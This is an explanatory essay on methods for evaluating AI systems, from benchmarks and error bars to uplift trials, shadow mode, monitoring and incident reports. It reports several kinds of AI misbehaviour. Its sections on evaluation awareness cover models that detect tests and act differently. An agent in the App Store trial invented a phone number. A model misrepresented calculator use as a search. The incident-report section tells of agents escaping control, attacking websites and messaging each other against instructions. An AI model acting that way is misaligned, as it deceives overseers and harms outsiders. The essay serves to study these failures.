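A valid metric can also stop being valid. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose the welfare office pays the software company a bonus for reducing wrongful refusals. The company could earn the whole bonus with a chatbot that tells everybody to apply, which would reduce the rate to zero without telling residents anything about whether they qualify.

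Goodhart's law is a serious problem only when somebody benefits from a better score and can get one without improving the system. The office could pair the metric with one that would get worse if someone gamed the first, such as the share of ineligible residents whom the chatbot encourages to apply. It could also keep a second test that doesn't affect the bonus. If results improve on the first test and stay flat on the second, the first has probably stopped measuring what the office cares about.

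### The test items represent the tasks of use

A language model's training text may include a benchmark's questions and answers. If so, the model's score partly reflects memorization, a problem known as contamination. A model with internet access can also look up the answers during the test.

The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. In its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, NIST tests models on data their developers cannot see. It announced the programme in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. Outside researchers can contribute datasets, and in return NIST tests leading models on them.

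A secret test prevents memorisation but may still match users' needs poorly. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, explored this with a computer simulation of the AI market with six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 customer groups. Each developer's model has a level of ability in six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. Each benchmark and each customer group weights those areas differently. The researchers did not tell any developer to game the tests. Goodhart's law enters the simulation because the developers learn from their scores which investments work.

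Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it fits best. When they changed all 13 benchmarks from public to private, the gap shrank on 10 and widened on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. Those three gaps widened in all ten runs in which language models played the developers.

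This happened because the private questions weighted the six areas slightly differently from the public ones. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model scores 50 on medical knowledge and 80 on reasoning. Its overall score is 60.5 on a public clinical test that gives knowledge 65% of the weight, and 65 on a private version that weights the two equally. The higher score suggests more help for doctors, even though the model hasn't changed. When the researchers hid the questions but kept the weights identical, no benchmark's gap widened consistently.

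Dave and colleagues chose the weights themselves and present the result as a hypothesis to test on real markets. With a different starting set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs where simple rules replaced the language models. Private tests still look worthwhile on this evidence because they helped in most cases, but an evaluator introducing one should check that it covers the same skills in the same proportions.

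Narrow sampling is a separate problem that can affect even a new, secret test. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers. About one benchmark in eight took its items only from readily available data.

NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, addresses the choice of test items before testing begins. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January 2026, describes its three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that evaluators should document what each benchmark measures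 and whether it matches their goal directly or is only a proxy. They should also give error bars and avoid claims beyond the benchmark's scope.

According to Smith, the draft recommends automated benchmarks for structured, verifiable and stable tasks, but describes them as less effective for tasks that are subjective, keep changing or involve people. By that standard, a benchmark works well for checking whether the rent chatbot applies a rule correctly, but poorly for checking whether residents understand its answer.

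### Error bars on a benchmark score

Even a benchmark with well-chosen questions is only a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The best estimate of both can be the same number, but the error bars differ.

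Suppose a model always gets 70 questions right on a 100-question benchmark, always gets 10 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 20, so its expected accuracy is 80%. If the evaluator only wants to know how the model does on these 100 questions, the only source of error is luck on the 20 uncertain ones. Estimating its accuracy on similar questions in general adds a second source of error, the choice of questions, since another 100 might have been harder.

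Let *n* be the number of questions, *K* the number of times the model answers each, and *p* its chance of getting a particular question right. The variances of the two estimates are:

benchmark accuracy: average of p(1 − p) / (n × K)

generalized accuracy: (variance of p between questions) / n + average of p(1 − p) / (n × K)

In the example, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.05 and the variance of *p* is 0.11. A 95% error bar extends about twice the square root of the total variance on either side.

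| | Each question once | Each question ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 100 questions | 80% ± 4.4 points | 80% ± 1.4 points |
| Accuracy on all similar questions | 80% ± 7.8 points | 80% ± 6.6 points |

Repeating the questions can shrink the first error bar almost to zero, but it can't reduce the second below about 6.5 points. To narrow the second error bar further, the evaluator needs new questions. Asking 1,000 different questions once each takes as many answers as asking 100 questions ten times, and it would reduce the second error bar to about 2.5 points.

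NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of the work, uses data from 22 models on three benchmarks to show that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. A buyer who chose the model with the higher score would then be relying partly on which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also tried a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. It often gives narrower error bars but requires more assumptions. It also shows how consistent the results are across repeated runs. The language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic puzzles. They answered each table question fairly consistently, but were more likely to get the same logic puzzle right on one run and wrong on the next.

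That difference matters to anyone deploying a system. If it always fails on the same tasks, the developer can fix those failures or send the tasks to a person, but nobody can plan around failures that occur on different tasks each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) bases this argument on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, and recommends that NIST treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. It also reports that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily.

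Neither error bar accounts for the difference between the benchmark and real use. The calculation for generalized accuracy treats the questions as a random sample of similar ones, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used any random sampling. If residents ask about topics the question writers never considered, adding questions from the same writers will make the estimate more precise, but it still won't measure accuracy on the questions residents ask.

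### Users and surroundings do not alter the result

A scripted test normally gives the system a complete question and scores one answer. Real users leave things out, phrase requests oddly, change their minds and give up halfway. Excluding this behavior makes tests fair and repeatable but lowers their ecological validity, the degree to which test conditions resemble real ones.

Many developers now use a second language model to play the user, but these simulated users can behave differently from real ones. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares a real conversation about building a house-hunting app for Kenya with a simulated replay. The real user started with the listings and how people would view them, gave the app's name and technical requirements in the third message, and asked about deployment later. The simulated user gave the name, the technology and the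 deployment plan in its first answer. A test with such a user doesn't measure how well a coding assistant handles requirements that arrive after it has started work.

Missing information can also change which of two systems is better. Suppose chatbot A is right 95% of the time when residents give all the facts and 60% of the time when they leave one out. Chatbot B is right 92% of the time with all the facts and 85% of the time without, because it asks follow-up questions. A scripted test with complete cases would favour A. But B does better once more than about 11% of residents leave out a fact. If half of them do, B is right 88.5% of the time and A 77.5%.

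Wording has a similar effect. The Princeton researchers found that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) often coped well when a tool crashed or returned garbled data, but could fail because someone phrased the same request differently.

Scripted tests can still be useful. Some systems, such as one that sorts scanned invoices overnight, have hardly any users, so the premise is nearly true for them. For other systems, the evaluator can add variation deliberately. The Princeton comment recommends rewording prompts, reordering data and simulating faults, then reporting how much the results change. This works for variation that the evaluator has thought of, but it helps less with what people do after reading an answer.

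Nubank, a digital bank, uses simulated customers more modestly, to catch faults in its customer-service agents, such as failed calls to other software. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank runs 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. The bank doesn't expect the simulation to reproduce real customers perfectly, and it still bases deployment decisions on results with real customers. This approach seems right, because a system that fails with cooperative simulated customers is unlikely to do better with impatient real ones.

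### The system behaves the same when tested

Language models can detect signs that a conversation is a test, an ability known as test awareness or evaluation awareness. If they then behave differently, the result may not apply to ordinary use, just as a visible speed check underestimates speeding because drivers slow down when they see the police.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and the rest from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Its measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Newer models have since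 replaced the ones in the study, so current figures are probably higher. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83 with an older collection of transcripts, and up to 0.95 for agents.

These numbers depend on which transcripts and questions researchers use. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, every model judged transcripts written by Claude, Anthropic's model, to be more lifelike than other transcripts, so the choice of transcripts can change which model appears most aware. Questions that brought out one model's ability worked badly on another.

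Asking a model directly whether it is being tested gives something like an upper bound on how often it recognises tests, provided that it answers honestly. A model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. Counting how often models mention a test unprompted gives a lower bound, which is usually much smaller. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), this rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. However, Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which spoken awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training.

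A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have detected the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six open models. In each, that activity distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the prompts with the most test-like internal activity were hardly more likely than others to produce a mention of testing.

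It is less clear whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that measured bias fell sharply when every prompt began with a note saying it was part of an evaluation. The effect appeared in almost all the models. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* found that changing the internal signals of awareness in open models also changed their safety behaviour, by amounts that differed between models. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

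These results can all be right, because a note in the prompt removes all doubt about whether the model is being tested, and most models in *Value Leakage* showed little sign of awareness without one. A model can act differently when it believes it is being tested, but it is still uncertain how often this distorts an ordinary evaluation. Evaluators also cannot apply a standard correction, because the effect could go in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences.

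Evaluators can partly check whether test awareness affects a result by comparing conversations where the model's reasoning mentions a test with those where it doesn't. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 1% of 10,000 test conversations. The rate is 0.5% in the 8,000 where its reasoning mentions a test and 3% in the other 2,000. The 3% is probably closer to the rate in real use, although the two groups of prompts may differ in other ways, and the model may have suspected a test in some of the 2,000 without mentioning it. Li and colleagues recommend publishing awareness scores alongside benchmark results. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model talked about being tested so often.

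### Tests built from real usage

Another response is to build the test from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers checked their forecasts against the same measurements on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

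They also measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions being tested (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how others are overseeing it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, seem to have made most of the traditional tests recognizable as tests. For the replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real conversations.

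The replay correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. For the types of disallowed content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replay's forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. Its worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to technical differences between the replay and the live product, which engineers could fix.

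Replay makes it much more plausible that the test items represent real use and that the model behaves normally. It captures the effect of users less well, because nobody knows what the user would have written after the new reply. It also doesn't validate the metric, which still depends on the graders recognising misbehaviour. The forecasts also assume that people will use the new model as they used the old one, but a large jump in ability could change how they use it.

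Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures emerge only under the full range of real use. Replay can catch some of these early. Williams and colleagues found that it would have revealed the calculator habit before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. But replay is likely to miss very rare failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

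Outside evaluators don't have a developer's logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses using public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons. Their forecasts of misbehavior rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. This is weak evidence about any single model, but outsiders can gather it without the developer's permission.

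### What laboratory tests do best

For some purposes a laboratory test is the best evidence available, even when one or more of the premises is in doubt.

One strength of a laboratory test is that another team can repeat it. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists scale and consistency as the advantages of automated evaluation.

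Laboratory control helps evaluators find causes, and it also lets them detect smaller differences between two systems because both can face identical cases. Suppose a developer runs two versions of the health assistant on the same 500 emergencies. The old version misses 20 and the new one misses 10, including 8 that both miss. Only the old version misses the other 12, and only the new one misses the other 2. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Suppose instead that the clinic uses each version for a month, and each handles 500 different emergencies, again with 20 and 10 misses. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time, and a change in the callers could also explain it.

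A comparison of this kind depends less on the four premises than a claim about the absolute error rate does. If the test cases are too easy for both versions, both measured miss rates will be too low, but the better version will usually still have the lower one. The ranking can be wrong when a feature of real use affects the two versions differently, like the missing facts that reversed the order of chatbots A and B.

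Finally, some conditions are too dangerous to try on the public. For example, an unreleased agent that can edit files and send network requests could cause the damage researchers want to predict if they let it act on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the software tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff.

The imitation was poor at first. When a third model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the third model picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

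If an agent deletes a company's files in such a simulation, the test shows that it can, even though the test can't establish how often this would happen in real use. A test in which the agent deletes nothing is weaker evidence that it won't do so in real use, because that conclusion still depends on all four premises.

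## Methods for gathering evidence from the field

Field methods can reduce the uncertainty that remains after a laboratory test. The table lists seven, starting with the most controlled.

| Method | What the evaluator controls | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Who gets the system, the task and the scoring | Do people do better with the system than without it? |
| Open-world evaluation | The task and the agent's tools | Can an agent finish a long, real task at all? |
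| Silent running | Who sees the output | How would the system have handled real cases? |
| Live comparison | Which user gets which version | Which version works better in use? |
| Staged release | How many people get the system, and when | Is it safe to give the system to more people? |
| Post-deployment monitoring | What to record | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Incident reports | Almost nothing | What goes wrong that nobody foresaw? |

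### Uplift trials

In an uplift trial, the evaluator randomly assigns each participant to a group that has the AI system or to a control group that doesn't. Both groups do the same task, and the evaluator compares them on an outcome chosen in advance. Because assignment is random, the groups should be roughly similar in other ways, such as education.

Suppose the welfare office gives half of its volunteers the rent chatbot and the other half the county's ordinary web page, then asks them all whether they qualify for help. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed is:

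people per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the average share of people who get the answer right and *d* is the smallest difference the office wants to detect. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual 5% significance test. If about half of the volunteers answer correctly, the office needs 400 people per group to detect a difference of 10 percentage points and 1,600 per group to detect a difference of 5 points.

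Few trials are that large. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), by Paskov, Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. By the rule of thumb, a trial with 110 people and a yes-or-no outcome can reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more.

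Small trials can miss real effects. This is a problem for safety research, since seven of the 16 studies examined whether a model could help an attacker. If a model raised the share of novices who complete a dangerous step from 10% to 25%, a trial with 110 people would miss the effect about half the time. A small trial that finds "no significant uplift" is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Trials that score performance on a scale sometimes need fewer people.

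An AI product can change during a trial, which rarely happens with a drug. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If some participants use the old version while others use the new one, the evaluator no longer knows what the trial is measuring. If everyone gets the update at once, the comparison may still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. The provider can prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends, but may have replaced that version by the time the results come out.

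People in the control group may use AI anyway. Suppose 60% of people succeed at a task with AI and 40% without it. If a quarter of the control group uses AI, 45% of that group will succeed, and the measured effect shrinks from 20 points to 15. The interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, and offering an "amnesty" after the study in which people can admit to cheating without penalty. Excluding the people who admit to it could bias the result, because they may be the ones who found the task hardest. It is usually better to keep everyone in their original group and divide the measured effect by the difference in AI use between the groups. In this example, everyone in the AI group and 25% of the control group used AI, so the difference is 75 points and the corrected effect is 15 / 0.75 = 20 points, provided that AI helped the people who cheated as much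 as it helped everyone else.

Participants' skill with AI varies too. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. Evaluators can measure skill at recruitment, balance it between the groups, or train everybody first. Training changes what the trial estimates. A trial with untrained people estimates the uplift on release day, but a safety decision may depend on what people can do two years later.

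The result depends on the control group. A chatbot may look very helpful compared with a confusing web page but useless compared with an experienced caseworker. Participants know whether they have the AI system, so their expectations can affect how they perform, although the people who grade their work needn't know. In misuse studies, researchers have to recruit students or professionals in place of real attackers and usually test only one route to the harmful goal. Finding that the AI system gives no advantage on that route doesn't rule out an advantage on others.

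Uplift trials raise ethical problems whether the risks are small or large. The clinic could not reasonably assign callers with chest pain to unchecked advice from the health assistant, so it would have to give volunteers written scenarios, which makes the trial safer but less realistic. In misuse trials, publishing the details could help an attacker. Three of the 16 studies will probably never be made public because of security or commercial concerns. Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access as a compromise, in which only readers who need the full details receive them.

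The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings may not reflect current practice at the largest developers. Official guidance is still at an early stage. On 24 November 2026, NIST's testing centre released the first public draft of SP 2400-801, which covers how to evaluate uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

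### Open-world evaluations

An uplift trial measures how much a system helps a person, but if an agent does the whole job itself, there may be no person to help. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving agents a few long, messy tasks in real settings and studying in detail what they do. Humans may step in when the agent gets stuck on something unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out). Kapoor and colleagues started a project, CRUX, to run such evaluations regularly.

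In the first CRUX evaluation, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent was built on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, and had its own virtual computer and accounts for email, code and app development. The researchers did two dry runs, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had made a decision.

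Humans intervened five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The agent caused the fifth by losing track of login details it already had. It also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the researchers for one, and the app's sound switch did nothing. A benchmark that scored only whether Apple published the app would have counted this as a success and missed both problems.

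The researchers had told the agent that it was in an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for help. They reasoned that finishing the task would demonstrate the ability whether or not the agent knew about the test. This reasoning seems right for the app, but it is less convincing for the phone number, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, because the agent may have invented the number to avoid asking for help.

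One run can't establish how reliable an agent is. An agent that succeeds in only 5% of attempts still has a 5% chance of succeeding on the first, so a single success is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 5% to 100%. A single failure is compatible with anything from 0% to 95%. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise the lower bound to about 74%, but ten runs like this one would cost around $10,000 unless the researchers reduced the cost of waiting. Kapoor and colleagues don't recommend open-world evaluations for ranking agents, because results can vary more between runs than between agents. They regard these evaluations as an early warning of new capabilities.

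Some of the burden of these tests falls on outsiders. In another project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch the first and flag problems as they happen. Four weeks before publishing, they also told Apple what they had found, since other people could use agents to flood the App Store with apps.

### Silent running

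In silent running, also called shadow mode, the system processes real cases but nobody acts on its answers. A human makes each decision as usual, and the evaluator later compares those decisions with the system's answers. The method gives the evaluator real inputs and the real base rate without exposing anyone to the system's mistakes.

The clinic could run the health assistant this way for a month. Nurses would answer 5,000 enquiries while the assistant silently read the typed notes and recorded what it would have advised. Suppose the nurse and the assistant disagree in 300 cases, and a doctor reviews all of them. The clinic would also need to review some of the 4,700 cases where they agree, because both could be wrong. If the doctor checks 200 of these at random and finds two shared errors, there are probably about 47 among the 4,700, though the true number could plausibly be from about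 6 to 170.

The clinic has to decide beforehand what to do if the assistant flags a heart attack that the nurse has missed. The doctor should review urgent disagreements immediately, because waiting until the end of the month would be indefensible. The assistant would then affect a few outcomes, and the clinic should record which ones.

Silent running can't show how people respond to the system. Callers never hear the assistant's advice, so nobody finds out whether they would understand or follow it. The nurse also chooses the questions, and the assistant might ask different ones. A lender that ran a system silently also wouldn't learn whether the applicants its staff rejected would have repaid.

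Privacy is also a concern, because callers' medical details go through a system that does nothing for them, and they may never know. The clinic should tell callers about the system and limit how long the developer can keep their data.

### Live comparison and staged release

A live comparison, or A/B test, randomly assigns real users to one of two versions of a chatbot. Both versions run at the same time, so a change in the rent rules during the test affects both. Each user should keep the same version, because people who have used one may treat the other differently. The test shows which version does better on the chosen metric, but not whether either is better than having no chatbot.

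Before the test begins, the evaluator needs to set a stopping rule that determines when it will end. Without one, the evaluator may check the results every week and stop as soon as one version is significantly ahead, which makes false positives more likely. If two versions are equally good, a single test at the 5% level will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. Checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises that rate to about 14%. Using a significance level of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall false positive rate back to 5%.

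A stopping rule can require weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. The welfare office could withdraw a new version on fairly weak evidence that it wrongly refuses more people, but require strong evidence before adopting it for everyone. The office would sometimes abandon a good version, but that seems a small loss compared with the harm of keeping a bad one.

In a staged release, an organisation gives the system to a small share of users, checks the results, and then extends it to more people or stops. Small stages limit harm, but they also provide less evidence. The welfare office could check the documents of every eligible resident in the first stage and set a stopping rule that would rarely halt a chatbot meeting the 4% limit on wrongful refusals.

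| | 200 eligible residents | 1,000 eligible residents |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if wrongful refusals reach | 14 | 52 |
| Chance of stopping if the true rate is 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Chance of stopping if the true rate is 6% | 31% | 87% |
| Expected wrongful refusals if the true rate is 6% | 12 | 60 |

With 200 residents, the office would probably fail to notice that the chatbot was over the limit. With 1,000, it would probably notice, but by then the chatbot would have wrongly refused about 60 people. The office can reduce the harm by having a caseworker contact everyone the chatbot refuses within a few days of the refusal. Each stage has to last long enough for the harm to appear, but moving slowly isn't enough to solve the problem.

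A staged release can also provide a comparison group. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study called phased roll-outs an underused opportunity, because companies often can't give a new product to everybody at once. Suppose the chatbot reaches the north of the county in March and the south in June. Between February and April, successful applications per 1,000 tenants rise from 40 to 46 in the north and from 38 to 41 in the south. The south had no chatbot yet, so its rise of three must have other causes, and the chatbot probably accounts for about three of the north's rise of six. This calculation assumes that both areas would otherwise have followed the same trend. It would be unreliable if the office had started in the north because tenants there were better with computers.

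Unlike people in an uplift trial, who have agreed to take part, users in a live comparison or a staged release often don't know they are in one. This hardly matters if the change is to the colour of a button. But if a new version might wrongly refuse somebody help with their rent, the office should tell users that the version is being tested and give them an easy way to reach a caseworker.

### Post-deployment monitoring

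Once everyone has the system, the evaluator usually has no control group. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column apply them to the rent chatbot.

| Category | NIST's question | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Wrongful refusals in a monthly sample |
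| Operational | Is service consistent across its infrastructure? | Hours offline and response times |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Share of residents who understand the answer |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to extract another resident's data |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Conversations stored for longer than the law allows |
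| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Change in evictions across the county |

Rao and colleagues based their work on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part in the workshops. The report is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't include tests of any monitoring method or estimates of how often monitoring fails.

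The most serious gap for the chatbot seems to be the lack of correct answers to compare with its output, because checking residents' documents is slow and expensive. A change in who uses the chatbot is easier to see. If the log shows more users with limited English, the office can expect more wrongful refusals, though only document checks can confirm them.

Participants also said that organisations often don't know what to monitor, and that trusted standards are lacking. Staff may use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see. Monitoring costs money, and companies have little incentive to share results that make them look bad.

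Human factors made up a larger share of the comments at the workshops than of the published literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. Asking users directly is only a partial remedy. One participant warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. If 2% of residents answer a survey and half of those respondents complain, the office can't conclude that half of all residents are dissatisfied.

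### Analysing conversations while protecting privacy

Conversation logs contain much more information than a survey, including details of people's illnesses, debts and family disputes. Developers have therefore built tools that analyse conversations without showing them to staff. Typically, a language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see only descriptions of groups above a minimum size. Anthropic's Clio is the best-known example.

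Rao and colleagues report that Clio's creators describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Suppose the minimum group size is 50. If 30 people out of a million ask about the same dangerous plan, their conversations will never appear as a group. Lowering the minimum to 10 would reveal the group but also make its members easier to identify. This kind of analysis is therefore better at describing common uses than at finding rare misuse, and a developer who wants to detect misuse needs a separate system that flags individual conversations.

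The Clio paper also cautions that the tool can't establish for certain what a user intended. A request to explain how a poison works could come from a novelist, a worried parent or someone planning a murder. The paper adds that the patterns Clio finds in Claude's conversations may not hold for other AI systems.

Outside researchers have more trouble getting access to logs. In March 2026, NIST announced an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for studying data that stays with its owner. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards for measuring the effects of AI, such as productivity gains. If the work succeeds, an independent team could calculate a failure rate from a company's logs without copying them.

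### Incident reports

An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have done so. Its great advantage is that it can cover a failure nobody anticipated. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven dimensions of reporting system design, including the system's policy goal and who submits the reports. These design choices affect what people can learn from the reports, as OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 show.

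In July 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports on the attack in late August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But OpenAI had not disclosed a separate incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki, a forum about coding, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). The agents had been active there since mid-May and had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits.

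Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of the agents on more websites. Agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded the agents' queries about FBI crime data, along with somebody's access key.

Leaving repeat incidents out of reports makes it impossible to tell how often a failure occurs. OpenAI explained its silence about the German wiki by saying the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. This is reasonable if the only purpose of reporting is to find new kinds of failure, because a second example may teach little.

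Delayed disclosure causes a different problem, because the people affected can't protect themselves until they know about the incident. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September.

Even complete and prompt reports would not give a rate by themselves. The number of reports depends on four quantities:

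reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures detected × share of detected failures reported

If reports double from 10 to 20 a month while use grows from one million to four million tasks, reports per million tasks have halved. The system may have become safer, or people may have become worse at noticing failures. A sudden rise in reports may only mean that journalists have started looking for failures. To calculate a failure rate, an evaluator needs the number of uses and some estimate of the share of failures that people notice and the share of those that they report.

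Public collections of incidents have the same weakness. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that labels news stories as AI incidents or hazards. One entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), has a summary written by AI. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that such monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers.

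A company that publishes more about its failures can look worse than one that publishes less. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue, includes 24 incidents from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't measure how often each company's agents misbehave.

Public reports of AI incidents often lack the information needed to find the cause. For example, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that these reports usually leave out the agent's written reasoning because it may be sensitive. An investigator who knows only that an agent edited a wiki can't tell whether it misunderstood an instruction or ignored one. Publishing everything would expose users' private requests, so it makes more sense to give full logs to an investigator and a shorter account to the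 public.

The OpenAI incidents also make it harder to distinguish the laboratory from the field. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the agents left messages for each other during an evaluation, against its instructions. The chemistry teacher had not agreed to take part in an evaluation, and the evaluators couldn't have arranged consent for a website they didn't expect the agents to visit. These incidents are strong evidence that agents can get out of a test, but they provide little information about how often a released product misbehaves.

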